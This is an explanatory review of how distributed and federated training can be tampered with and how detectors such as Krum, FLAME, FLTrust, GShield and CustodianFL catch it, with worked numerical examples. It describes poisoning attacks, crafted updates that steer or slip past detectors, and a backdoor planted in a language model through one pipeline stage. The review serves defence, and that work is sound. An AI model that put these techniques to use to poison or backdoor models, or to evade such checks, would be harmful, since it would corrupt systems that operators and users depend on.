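# Detecting Tampering and Anomalies in Distributed AI Training

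## How distributed training works and where tampering can enter

In distributed training, several machines train one machine learning model at the same time. A model consists of parameters, often billions of numbers that determine its output. Training changes these numbers in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on example data. One machine rarely has the memory and speed that a large model requires. Distributed training also helps when data cannot be pooled, e.g. when hospitals cannot combine their records. A participant (also called a "client", "worker" or "node" in papers) is a machine or organisation that does part of the training. A coordinator is a central server that merges the participants' work.

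The best-known language models are reportedly trained on tens of thousands of processors in one place (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026, *SENTINEL*). *SENTINEL* studies the alternative, in which independent owners of computers train a model together over long distances, and it includes one such training run on 128 rented machines. Where the data must stay put, organisations use federated learning, in which each participant keeps its data and sends only an update, the change to the model's parameters computed from that data. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes growing use of the method in finance, healthcare, smart cities and networks of connected devices, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) also names healthcare and finance. A list of sectors is weaker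 evidence of use than a count of running systems, but a corrupted model could do real harm in these fields.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had mobile phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round goes as follows:

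1. The coordinator picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them divides its own data into small batches. For every batch it computes the gradient, i.e. the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It may pass over its data several times.
3. Each sends the result back, either as a complete model or as an update.
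4. The coordinator averages the updates, gives more weight to participants with more data, and adds the average to the model.

As a formula, with w for the parameters, uₖ for the update from participant k, nₖ for the number of examples that this participant holds, and n for the total over all participants in the round:

w(new) = w(old) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

Suppose the model has a single parameter and three participants hold 100 examples each. Their honest updates are +0.10, +0.12 and +0.08, so the parameter rises by 0.10. If the third participant sends −5.00 instead, the average becomes (0.10 + 0.12 − 5.00) / 3 = −1.59, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction, about sixteen times as far as it should have moved. The coordinator never sees the data, so it must also rely on the number of examples each participant reports, nₖ. If the third participant claims 800 examples, the average becomes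 −3.98. An attacker who can guess the other updates can choose the result, for example by sending 3 × (−1) − 0.22 = −3.22 to make the average exactly −1. With more honest participants, the attacker can still do this but needs a larger update. McMahan and colleagues recognized that participants might send corrupted updates but explicitly left the problem outside the scope of their paper.

Distrusting any update that differs from the rest can penalise honest participants when data are uneven, meaning that they differ in kind from one participant to another (also called non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed"). If nine phones belong to people who write in English and the tenth to someone who writes in Finnish, the tenth phone's update will stand out in every round even though it is honest. Participants also differ in how much data they hold. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues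 warn that uneven data weaken the usual defences and make attacks harder to spot, since a skewed update is then not unusual.

### Pipeline-parallel training

Federated averaging requires every participant to hold the whole model, which ordinary hardware cannot do once the model has billions of parameters. Pipeline-parallel training therefore splits the model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation, into stages, and each participant holds one stage. The first stage turns a batch of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next stage, which computes its own activations from them. This continues until the last stage, which computes the loss. Starting from the last stage, each participant then sends the previous stage an activation gradient, which describes how the loss would change if that stage's activations changed. Each participant also updates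 the parameters of its own layers to reduce the loss. Usually several participants hold copies of the same stage, work on different batches and average their updates. The main experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues used 16 stages with 8 participants each.

A participant in a pipeline can thus corrupt the activations it sends forward, the gradients it sends back, and the parameters of its own stage. In the experiments, on a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, a quarter of the participants at each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of those acted at any one time. Without a defence, attackers who sent zeros in place of activations left the model with a loss of 11.76, compared with 3.82 in a run without attacks. Noise that stayed close to the normal statistical range raised the loss to about 7.7 in the activations, but only to about 4.2 in the gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues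 give two reasons why the activation attack did more damage. Activations are far larger numbers than gradients, which leaves more room for damage. A false activation also disturbs all later layers and, through the loss, the gradients of every layer, whereas a false gradient reaches only earlier layers.

This dependence also makes it harder to identify who tampered. An honest participant that receives corrupted activations will produce abnormal activations of its own, and the error may grow and not cross the alarm threshold until several stages later, at another honest machine. In federated averaging, by contrast, the coordinator receives each participant's update separately.

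### Training without a coordinator

Participants can also merge models among themselves. The most popular approach of this type, according to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), is gossip averaging, in which each participant repeatedly replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models. The network can take many shapes, such as the ring in *FedSharp* (2026), where each participant sends its model to a fixed number of successors.

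*FedBGS* (2026) argues that training without a server removes the risk of a malicious or faulty one. But then no one sees all the updates, and a hostile participant can send different models to different neighbours. Computer scientists call a fault that looks different to different observers a Byzantine fault, after a story about generals who must agree to attack or retreat while traitors send conflicting messages. Machine learning papers use "Byzantine" more loosely, for a participant that may send anything. Plain gossip averaging fails against such participants for the same reason as the three-participant average above.

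### The points of entry

Taken together, the arrangements offer five places at which someone can corrupt the model.

| Point of entry | Who can reach it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A participant, or anyone who supplies its data | Examples or their labels; the participant's calculation stays correct |
| Updates | A participant, or someone who intercepts the connection | The numbers that go into the merged model |
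| Intermediate results | A participant that holds a pipeline stage | Activations and activation gradients |
| Coordinator | Its operator, or an intruder | The merging itself, or the merged model |
| Stored model files | Whoever supplies or can overwrite the starting model or a saved copy | Any parameter, before training or between rounds |

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data or through the updates. Raj P V and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training process directly. Data poisoning requires less access and may require very little material. Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST says in slides from 2025 that an attacker needs to poison only about 0.001% of the training data. Language models offer several openings for data poisoning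 because developers refine them in stages after the initial training, each with its own dataset. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers attacks in which different attackers poison different stages.

The coordinator is an attractive target because whoever controls it can alter the merged model directly. They can also read individual updates unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

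Tampering can also enter through stored files, which are easy to overlook. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that strangers training a model together have to start from an openly available one, since a secret model would not remain secret. Vassilev warns that open models may carry backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A detector that compares updates with one another cannot detect a backdoor in the starting file, because every participant begins with the same corrupted parameters and none deviates.

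### Sabotage, backdoors and faults

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. The damage shows in the loss, so the people running the training will notice that something is wrong, even if they cannot tell who did it.

A backdoor may not show up in the loss curve. Ersoy and colleagues controlled one of four pipeline stages of a one-billion-parameter language model and planted a backdoor that cut the rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 80% to 6% when the prompt contained a trigger word. The loss on ordinary text hardly changed. A detector built to catch sabotage may not help either. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed theirs for attacks that interrupt training, and they list backdoors among the remaining threats.

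An update can be corrupted without an attacker, through a software error, an outdated copy of the model, or silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Free-riders also send trivial or recycled work to collect a reward or a copy of the finished model. A detector that looks for deviation will flag both a broken processor and a saboteur, because intent can't be determined from the update's values alone. The cause matters when someone must decide whether to repair a machine or ban its owner. It also affects what a detector can assume, because attackers, unlike faults, may adapt to it.

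### Exclude, limit or repeat

A coordinator can respond to bad contributions by identifying who sends them. It scores each submission against a reference for normal behaviour and excludes participants who deviate too far or too often. This removes the source of the bad contributions, but it risks expelling honest participants whose submissions are unusual, such as someone who writes in Finnish.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a merging rule that limits the influence of extreme updates, without accusing any participant. If the coordinator in the earlier example takes the median of +0.10, +0.12 and −5.00, it gets +0.10. It does not learn who sent the −5.00, so the attacker can try again in each round. The rule also discards information when an unusual update is honest. It needs several estimates of the same quantity, which a pipeline has where copies of one stage average their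 corrections. Activations from different batches and layers are not interchangeable, so the coordinator cannot usefully take their median. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore treat robust aggregation and detection as complementary. Training still converged when they combined their detector between stages with robust merging rules between copies of a stage.

The remaining option is for someone else to repeat the computation and compare the results. Repeating all of it catches every false calculation if the checker is honest and the two machines produce matching numbers, but it uses half the available capacity. In a comparison that Dolatabadi and colleagues describe as conceptual, duplication catches all attackers and flags no honest participants, but halves training speed. Their detector, at full speed, caught 87.2% of the malicious participants, and 91.9% of those it flagged were malicious.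 Random spot checks would take less computation than full repetition, but the researchers reject them because some attacks ruin a training run within a few steps. Repetition also requires access to the participant's data, which federated learning is designed to avoid, and it doesn't detect poisoned data if the calculation on that data is correct.

### The honest-majority assumption

Most methods of detection and robust aggregation assume that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. The reason lies in the reference. If the coordinator has no independent knowledge of what a good update looks like, it has to infer this from the updates it receives, and whoever controls most of them controls the inference. With five participants and two attackers, the median still falls within the range of the honest updates. With three attackers who all send −5.00, the median is −5.00, and the two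 honest participants are now the outliers. (The stricter limit known from distributed computing, fewer than one third, belongs to a different task: exact agreement among machines that exchange unsigned messages.)

An honest majority across the whole network may not protect a participant that compares its model with only a few others. Suppose that 20 of 100 participants in a gossip network are malicious and that each honest one merges its own model with those of four others, chosen at random. The chance that at least three of the four are malicious is about 2.5%, so on average two of the 80 honest participants merge mostly malicious models in each round. Larger samples make this rarer, and El Mrini and colleagues prove that the sample needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of participants.

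Pipelines have the same problem at each stage. For p stages with d participants each, assigned at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage keeps an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of malicious participants b satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

With 64 participants at each of 16 stages and ε = 0.05, the formula permits 294 malicious participants out of 1,024. With 8 per stage, as in the main experiments, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. Those experiments also fixed the proportion of attackers at every stage in advance, which a real operator cannot do.

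The honest majority is also counted in accounts, not people. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many participants, and networks that admit anyone are vulnerable. The proportions of cheating participants that researchers test are worst cases, not estimates of how many will cheat. They range from about 19% to 47% in the eight earlier papers that Dolatabadi and colleagues list. Methods can work without an honest majority if they have another source of trust, such as a trusted machine that repeats the work or clean data held by the coordinator.

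### How to measure a detector

Take 100 participants, 10 of them malicious. A detector flags 12, of whom 8 are malicious and 4 honest.

Precision is the share of flagged participants that are malicious, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of malicious participants that the detector flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest participants that it flags, 4 of 90, or 4.4%.

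Precision depends heavily on how common attackers are. If only one of the 100 participants is malicious and the detector has the same recall and false positive rate, it flags an average of 0.8 attackers and 4.4 honest participants, and precision drops to about 15%. A precision figure from an experiment with 25% attackers therefore does not apply to a network where attackers are rare.

The false positive rate can also refer to submissions instead of participants, and the two rates differ greatly in practice. Even a 1% rate per submission will produce about 900 false flags if 90 honest participants each submit 1,000 times.

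Detection delay is the number of rounds or steps between the start of tampering and the alarm or ban. If a participant begins to send false updates in round 40 and the coordinator bans it in round 47, the delay is seven rounds, and the damage from those rounds is already in the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured average delays before a ban that ranged from one step for crude gradient attacks to about 230 steps for subtle noise in the gradients. In the slowest case, the detector caught 79% of the attackers. The average delay excludes the 21% it missed, so a short delay means little unless recall is also high.

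## Scoring what each participant sends

To flag a participant, a detector must first reduce the participant's update, a list of perhaps millions of numbers, to a single score that measures how suspicious the update is. Most methods compute this score from the update's length, its direction, or its distance from other updates. They differ mainly in what they compare the update with, which is called the reference.

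### Length, direction and distance

The length of an update u with entries u₁ to u_d, also called its norm, is

‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two updates, u and v, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The distance between them is the length of their difference, ‖u − v‖.

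Suppose a model has two parameters and five participants send updates. A, B and C hold similar data. D is honest but holds unusual data, like the phone user who writes in Finnish. E is hostile and trains on data like A's, then reverses the sign of its update. The cosine is measured against a reference, here the median of each coordinate, (4, 3).

| Participant | Update | Length | Cosine with the median | Average distance to the other four |
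|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.96 | 4.16 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 3.79 |
| C | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 0.99 | 4.06 |
| D | (6, 1) | 6.08 | 0.89 | 5.24 |
| E (hostile) | (−3, −4) | 5.00 | −0.96 | 10.21 |

A check on length alone would pass E and flag D. Cosine and distance both rank E as the most suspicious, with D second. Now suppose E instead sends (30, 40), which points in the right direction but is ten times too long. The median becomes (4, 4), and E's cosine with it is 0.99, as high as anyone's, but its length of 50 stands out. A detector therefore needs to check both length and direction.

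The same formulas apply to a model with a million parameters, but small, well-placed changes barely affect the result. Suppose the entries of honest updates vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two honest updates then lie about 14.14 apart. An attacker who shifts 100 chosen parameters by 0.1 each, ten times the normal variation, raises this distance only to about 14.18. This is one reason to score a single layer instead of the whole model, as some newer methods do, and the other is that it is faster.

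### Distance to neighbours: Krum

Blanchard and colleagues published Krum in 2017. It requires an upper limit f on the number of malicious participants among the n who take part in a round, and proceeds as follows:

1. The coordinator computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. The sum is the score.
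3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores all the rest. A variant, multi-Krum, averages the m updates with the lowest scores.

In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score covers two neighbours. C scores 2, A and B score 3, D scores 21 and E scores 198. Krum adopts C's update. Multi-Krum with m = 3 averages A, B and C, which gives (3.67, 3.67), whereas the average of all four honest updates is (4.25, 3.00). Both versions exclude the attacker, E, but they also discard D's honest update.

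Krum thus assumes that honest updates form one tight group and that the operator has a sound estimate of f, the number of attackers. Uneven data undermine the first assumption. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) objects to the second because attackers do not reveal their number, and adds that Krum discards honest updates even when nobody attacks. *SecureFed-AI* (Khudier, Abbas and Abdulhadi, 2026) points out that Krum's guarantee holds only if the number of participants, n, is at least 2f + 3, so tolerating one attacker requires at least five participants.

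Krum now looks weak as a complete defence. In a test without attackers, Khudier and colleagues found that a model trained with Krum reached 84.2% accuracy, against 91.2% with plain averaging. They used four participants, which is too few for Krum's guarantee to apply if one of them is malicious. Researchers still use Krum as a standard comparison in experiments and as a component of newer systems, which use multi-Krum to get a rough picture of the honest majority.

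### Clustering, clipping and noise: FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME (2022) against backdoors. It does not require an estimate of the number of attackers, only that they are a minority, and combines three measures:

1. The coordinator computes the cosine between every pair of submissions and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups in data. The group must contain more than half of the participants. The coordinator rejects everyone outside it.
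2. It shortens every remaining update that exceeds the median length to that length. This is clipping.
3. It averages the results and adds random noise to each parameter, in proportion to the median length, in order to blur any trace of a backdoor that has slipped through.

The cosines among A, B and C are 0.96 or higher. D's cosines with them range from 0.72 to 0.89, and E's cosines with all the others are negative. A, B and C already form a majority of the five, so the majority group may exclude D as well as E. The median length is 5, so clipping shrinks C from (4, 4) to (3.54, 3.54). The cosines cannot distinguish an update like (30, 40) from an honest one, but clipping would remove most of its effect.

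FLAME relies on most honest updates pointing in roughly the same direction. If 60 participants write in English and 40 in Finnish, their updates may form two dense groups, and the coordinator would then exclude the smaller one even though every participant is honest.

The best available measurement suggests that such losses are large. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, tested several detectors on five image datasets with 100 to 400 participants. When there were no attackers, FLAME cleared only 56% to 65% of the participants and excluded the rest, all of whom were honest.

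In Dou and colleagues' results with 30% attackers, the columns for false positives and missed attackers appear to be swapped. For one method on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, they list a false positive rate of 60%, no missed attackers and an overall accuracy of 82%. Flagging 60% of honest participants would limit accuracy to 58%, whereas missing 60% of attackers and flagging nobody else would give exactly 82%. The figures for FLAME are also consistent once the columns are swapped. They then show that it flagged 24% to 28% of honest participants and missed 9% to 20% of attackers under an attack that optimises malicious updates to push the merged model off course.

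Dou and colleagues are also promoting SafeFL, a competitor to FLAME. They report that one version of SafeFL clears 92% to 99% of participants when all are honest, which is impossible because that version flags about half of them by design. FLAME's poor result without attackers is at least plausible, since its rule requires a group of only just over half the participants.

### Comparison with a trusted update: FLTrust

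Krum and FLAME both derive their reference from the updates themselves, which is why they need an honest majority. FLTrust (Cao and colleagues, 2021) obtains it elsewhere. The coordinator collects a small clean dataset of its own, and each round then runs as follows:

1. The coordinator trains the current model on its clean data, as if it were a participant. The result is the trusted update g.
2. It gives each participant's update u a trust score of max(0, cos(u, g)). An update that points away from g scores zero.
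3. It rescales every update to the length of g, so that nobody gains influence by sending large numbers.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the trusted update is (4, 2). The trust scores are then 0.89 for A, 0.98 for B, 0.95 for C, 0.96 for D and 0 for E, and the model moves by (3.47, 2.52). The other two methods put D at risk because it is in a minority, but here it ranks above A. Because the scores depend on the trusted update rather than on agreement among participants, FLTrust can in principle work even if most participants are malicious.

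The method requires clean data that resemble the participants' data. If the clean data contained nothing like D's and produced the trusted update (−1, 4), D's cosine would be slightly negative and its trust score would be zero, the same as the attacker's. Dou and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic because participants' data stay on their devices, so the coordinator cannot know what a representative sample would look like. A hospital network with a public dataset in the same specialty can meet the requirement more easily than the maker of a phone keyboard.

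Dou and colleagues tested FLTrust, counting a participant as cleared if its submission aligned positively with the trusted reference. When all participants were honest, FLTrust cleared 75% to 89% of them, more than FLAME did. Against an attacker who adapts to the defence, its overall accuracy was between 70% and 79%. That is at most nine percentage points above the 70% that a detector would score by never flagging anyone when 30% of participants are malicious.

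SafeFL replaces the clean data with synthetic examples. During the first 25 to 30 rounds, the coordinator clusters the submitted models, merges only the largest cluster and stores the resulting models. It then generates 100 synthetic examples such that training on them moves the model from one stored state to a later one. From then on, it measures each submitted model's loss on these examples and, in the better version of SafeFL, keeps the models in the largest cluster of similar losses. This method needs no clean data, but it again needs an honest majority, because the stored models come from the largest cluster. Dou and colleagues report 94% to 100% accuracy for this version across all the attacks they tested, but the impossible figure reported for the other version is a reason to wait for an independent test.

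### Scorers that learn what is normal

An operator can train a second model, such as an autoencoder, to recognise normal updates instead of choosing a geometric rule. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on honest updates, it rebuilds similar updates well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score for an update u is its reconstruction error ‖u − û‖, where û is the rebuilt update.

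Which updates count as familiar depends on the autoencoder's design. The simplest autoencoder for the two-dimensional example keeps a single number, the position along the line through (0, 0) and (4, 3). Its error is 1.4 for A, 2.8 for D and 1.4 for E. E has the same error as A because it is just as close to the line, even though it lies on the other side of zero. A network that also learns the average honest update and measures variation around it would avoid this mistake.

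The greater obstacle is getting data to train the autoencoder. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* that an autoencoder needs many honest updates, which are hard to obtain. An operator who collects them from the live system must already know which participants are honest. Updates from an earlier project help only if honest training looks the same in both projects.

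Raza and colleagues therefore train their scorer on a public dataset. The coordinator trains a reference model on part of it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. A one-class support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary around examples of a single kind, learns the normal range of these records. To check a participant, the coordinator loads the submitted parameters into the reference model, runs the remaining public examples through it and calculates the share of records that fall outside the boundary. If the reference model's own share is 4% on its training examples and 6% on the remaining ones, the limit is 6% plus the difference, or 8%. They built the detector for heart recordings and human movement recognition. Its weakness, like FLTrust's, is that the public data must cover every class in the participants' data.

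An isolation forest does not need to rebuild anything. It consists of many random trees, each of which picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this until every item is on its own. Unusual items end up alone after few cuts. If h is the average number of cuts for an item and c the average expected for a dataset of that size, the usual score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

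A score near 1 indicates an anomaly. In the example, the first coordinates are −3, 3, 4, 4 and 6. A random cut between −3 and 6 has a 67% chance of falling between −3 and 3, which isolates E, and a 22% chance of isolating D. On the second coordinate, the chances are 63% for E and zero for D.

In **SecureFed-AI**, Khudier and colleagues apply an isolation forest to federated learning. The forest receives 11 statistical features of each update, including the mean, the standard deviation, two measures of length and the share of entries near zero, rather than the update itself, which has about 110 million entries in the language model they use. The forest has 100 trees and learns the normal range from the first three phases of training, which yield about a dozen updates with four participants. It then assigns each new update a threat probability. The coordinator rejects updates that score above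 0.8, but never from more than 40% of participants in a round, so with four participants it can reject only one.

In the main experiment, four participants, one of them malicious, trained the model to tell positive from negative film reviews. Each held 10,000 reviews, 20% to 80% of them positive. Over five repetitions, the detector caught 98.7% of updates with random noise, 96.4% of manipulated models and 94.2% of backdoors, with an overall false positive rate of 4.4%. When Khudier and colleagues cut the number of features from 11 to 5, the detection rate fell by 6.7 points. With 64 participants, the detection rate was still 94.0%.

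The stated precision of 96.4% is too high for one attacker among four participants. Of every 100 updates, 25 are malicious. The detector catches about 24 of them but also flags about 3 of the 75 honest updates, which gives a precision of about 88%.

The approach assumes that honest updates have similar summary statistics and that the first phases are free of attacks. It tolerates differences in direction, which helps with uneven data but can also discard evidence of an attack. For example, reversing the sign of an update changes its mean but not its standard deviation, length or share of near-zero entries. Khudier and colleagues include sign reversal among the attacks they detect, so the feature set evidently preserves some trace of it. It is less certain that it would do so for a model whose honest updates average close to zero.

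**GShield.** The reference in *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) is a learned range of normal similarity. The system starts with 5, 10 or 15 "safe rounds", in which it assumes that nobody attacks. In each of them the coordinator takes only the gradients of the model's last layer, computes the cosines between participants and divides the participants into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as honest and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarity scores. Averaged over the safe rounds, these give a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Afterwards, the coordinator scores each update by

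d = |similarity − μ| / σ

and rejects it if d exceeds a fixed limit. With μ = 0.85 and σ = 0.05, a similarity of 0.60 gives d = 5. A similarity of 0.99 gives d = 2.8, so the score also rises when an update agrees with the others too closely, which might happen if attackers send copies of the same update.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested GShield on two datasets of network traffic and two of images, all unevenly divided among 50 participants, half of whom took part in each round. Between 5% and 25% of participants were malicious and relabelled examples of one class as another. The main measure was the share of examples from the attacked class that the finished model still recognised. On one of the traffic datasets, with 25% attackers and five safe rounds, GShield scored 76.8%, while Krum, FLAME, the median and the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values) all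 scored below 0.3%. The gap was much smaller on images. For pictures of clothing, with 25% attackers and 15 safe rounds, GShield scored 94.0% and FLAME 93.7%.

Some of the results are erratic. On the same traffic dataset with five safe rounds, recognition under FLAME was 36% with 5% attackers but 75% with 10%, although more attackers should lower it. Differences between individual results therefore deserve little weight. The experiments also measure how well the model performs, not the share of honest participants that GShield rejects.

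The method depends critically on the safe rounds being free of attackers. An attacker who is present from the start can help define what counts as normal, and Han and colleagues stress that attacks may well begin early in training. Keeping μ and σ fixed also assumes that honest participants will agree to the same degree throughout training. Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave colluding attackers, adaptive attackers and a self-updating baseline to future work.

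### A cheap check before the full test: CustodianFL

Krum and FLAME incur losses in honest rounds, so it is unclear whether the coordinator should filter when nothing seems wrong. Han and colleagues propose CustodianFL, which filters only after a warning. They presented it at a security workshop in February 2026, together with a cryptographic proof that lets participants verify the coordinator's checks.

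In the first stage, the coordinator computes each submitted model's cosine similarity to the previous shared model and to the model that the same participant sent last time. If any similarity falls below a limit (0.5 worked well), the second stage begins. Otherwise, the coordinator merges all the models as usual. The first stage never excludes anyone, so a false warning does no harm unless the second stage then makes an error.

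The second stage compares participants with one another. The coordinator computes each submitted model's distance from the previous shared model and removes every model whose distance exceeds μ + 0.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances. In the first round, when there is no earlier model, the coordinator runs this stage automatically and obtains a reference from multi-Krum. To save time, both stages use only the second-to-last layer, which has 7,936 of the roughly 1.2 million parameters in the handwriting recognition model.

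Han and colleagues ran experiments on handwriting, photographs and lines from Shakespeare, mostly with 10 participants and in one case with up to 100. The attacks were random parameters, parameters set to zero, false labels and a backdoor attack meant to replace the shared model. With 40% attackers, the first stage was right at least 93% of the time about whether an attack was under way, and the second stage caught every submission with random parameters and removed no honest one. With 10% attackers, the finished model was about as accurate as one trained without attacks, and more accurate than models trained with multi-Krum and the other defences tested.

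These attacks are crude, and the choice of scores matters more against subtler ones. The first stage compares whole models, or a whole layer, and not updates. Suppose the shared model is (40, 30) when E sends (−3, −4). E's model is then (37, 26), and its cosine with the shared model is 0.9995, nowhere near the limit of 0.5. A reversed update can thus pass unnoticed whenever updates are small beside the parameters, e.g. late in training. (Parameters that are all zero have no direction, so the cosine is undefined and the programmer must handle that case separately.)

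The distance in the second stage is the length of the update, since the update is the difference between the submitted model and the previous shared one. For the five updates, the cut-off is 5.60, so the test would remove C and D and keep E. Han and colleagues also describe a version to defend against adaptive attackers, which computes its reference from the current round with multi-Krum and scores the full model. On the same five updates, that version removes only E.

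If honest distances follow a bell curve and nobody is attacking, about 31% of them lie above μ + 0.5σ, and the second stage would wrongly flag those submissions. Extreme submissions, when present, prevent this by pulling the mean and the cut-off far above the honest values. CustodianFL therefore protects honest participants mainly by running the second stage only when the first detects a possible attack, and a large honest change from one round to the next could cause a false alarm.

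### Inputs, assumptions and costs

The running times below come from experiments by Sameera K. M. and colleagues, except for those of SecureFed-AI, which come from Khudier and colleagues. Each group used its own hardware and models, so only times from the same experiments are comparable.

| Method | Input besides the current updates | Assumption about honest updates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
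| Krum | Upper limit on the number of attackers | They form one tight group | A distance for every pair of participants; 0.2 to 0.7 seconds |
| FLAME | None | More than half point in similar directions | A cosine for every pair, plus clustering; 0.4 to 1.9 seconds |
| FLTrust | Small clean dataset | They point roughly the same way as the update from the clean data | Coordinator trains in every round; one cosine per participant |
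| Autoencoder | Many updates known to be honest | They resemble the updates used to train it | Training in advance; one reconstruction per update |
| SecureFed-AI | First three phases without attacks | Their summary statistics stay within the early range | 0.37 seconds on top of 2.85, including its merging rule |
| GShield | 5 to 15 rounds without attacks | They agree with one another as much as in the early rounds | Cosines on the last layer, plus clustering; 0.1 to 0.4 seconds |
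| CustodianFL | Previous shared model and each participant's previous model | Models change direction little between rounds, and honest updates are shorter than malicious ones | Storage of earlier models; two cosines per participant, and distances after a warning |

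## Combining evidence from several sources

Every method described so far assesses a participant by its update, which shows the outcome of training but not the data behind it. If a water company trains correctly on false sensor readings, it sends the same update as an honest company with those readings would, and that update may look normal. Other records can provide some of the missing information about the data, but each is also incomplete.

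| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Unusual length, direction or distance from other updates | False data behind a normal-looking update; changes that stay within honest variation |
| Training data checks | Readings or labels that contradict a known rule, e.g. a law of physics | Tampering with the update after training; false data that obey the rules; data withheld from the check |
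| Merged model's behaviour on held-out data | Lower accuracy or a shift in errors, whatever the cause | The culprit; backdoors whose trigger is absent from the test data; damage to rare cases |
| Other participants' verdicts | Damage that appears only on data the coordinator does not have | Damage that none of the voters' data bring out; the truth, if too many voters lie |
| Machine and network logs | Failed logins, late or repeated messages, sudden bursts of traffic, hardware errors | Poisoning by a legitimate participant through normal channels; events on a machine whose owner can edit the log |

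### Checking data against physical laws

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests a data check and several update checks against the same attacks. It simulates a group of water plants that jointly train an intrusion detector, an autoencoder trained on normal sensor readings. A hostile plant trains on readings from an attack and passes them off as normal. The shared detector then learns to reconstruct those readings too, and may not raise an alarm when that attack happens.

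The data check uses two physical facts. A running pump delivers roughly its usual flow and a stopped pump delivers none, and the level in a tank depends on what flows in and out. For example, a tank with a cross-section of 2 m² that takes in 3.6 m³ of water per hour and releases none must rise by 2.5 mm in five seconds. If the recorded level falls instead, at least one of the readings is wrong. The check works as follows:

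1. A program derives such rules from a recording of normal operation, without using the plant's design drawings.
2. For each rule, it finds the deviation that only 0.1% of honest readings exceed and multiplies it by 1.5. The result is the rule's tolerance.
3. The coordinator accepts a plant's update only if at most 1% of the rows in its training data break any rule by more than the tolerance. A row contains all the readings from one moment.

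Most of the experiments used records from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research, with 51 sensors and actuators. Nijsse and colleagues divided the records among ten participants, three of them malicious, and tested seven merging rules against eight attacks. In four attacks, the malicious participants falsified their data by replaying recordings of earlier attacks, shifting the pump states by five minutes relative to the other readings, shuffling the pump states, or adding small errors optimised to cause damage. In the other four, they trained on honest data and tampered only with the update, by reversing its sign, enlarging it, contributing no real work, or pushing it as far from the honest updates as they could without making it an outlier (the min-max attack).

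The results for the four attacks on data are below. Loss is the percentage-point drop in the share of readings from the targeted attacks that the finished detector flags.

| Merging rule | Malicious updates accepted | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Clipping | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| FoolsGold, which penalises participants whose updates stay alike over many rounds | 73% to 100% | 4.0 with shifted pump states, 6.0 with optimised errors |
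| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FLTrust | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |

Four of the seven rules accepted most or all of the updates trained on false data. Krum accepted none of them but had the largest loss, because it discards the updates from all but one plant. FLTrust, which uses clean data held on the server, performed best.

The data check rejected all the false data in these experiments, but it let through every participant who tampered only with the update, since their data were genuine. The merging rule was the only protection against those attacks. FLTrust lost at most 1.5 points, while plain averaging lost 8.8 when attackers enlarged their updates and Krum lost 14.7 under the min-max attack.

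A test of the merged model would probably not have exposed the false data. In 20 repetitions with plain averaging, replayed attacks reduced the share of targeted readings that the detector flagged from about 20% to 13%, and the data check restored it to 19%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the whole test record, stayed at about 0.77 throughout, because the targeted attacks make up only a small part of that record. (The figures also show that the detector missed most of these readings even without poisoning.)

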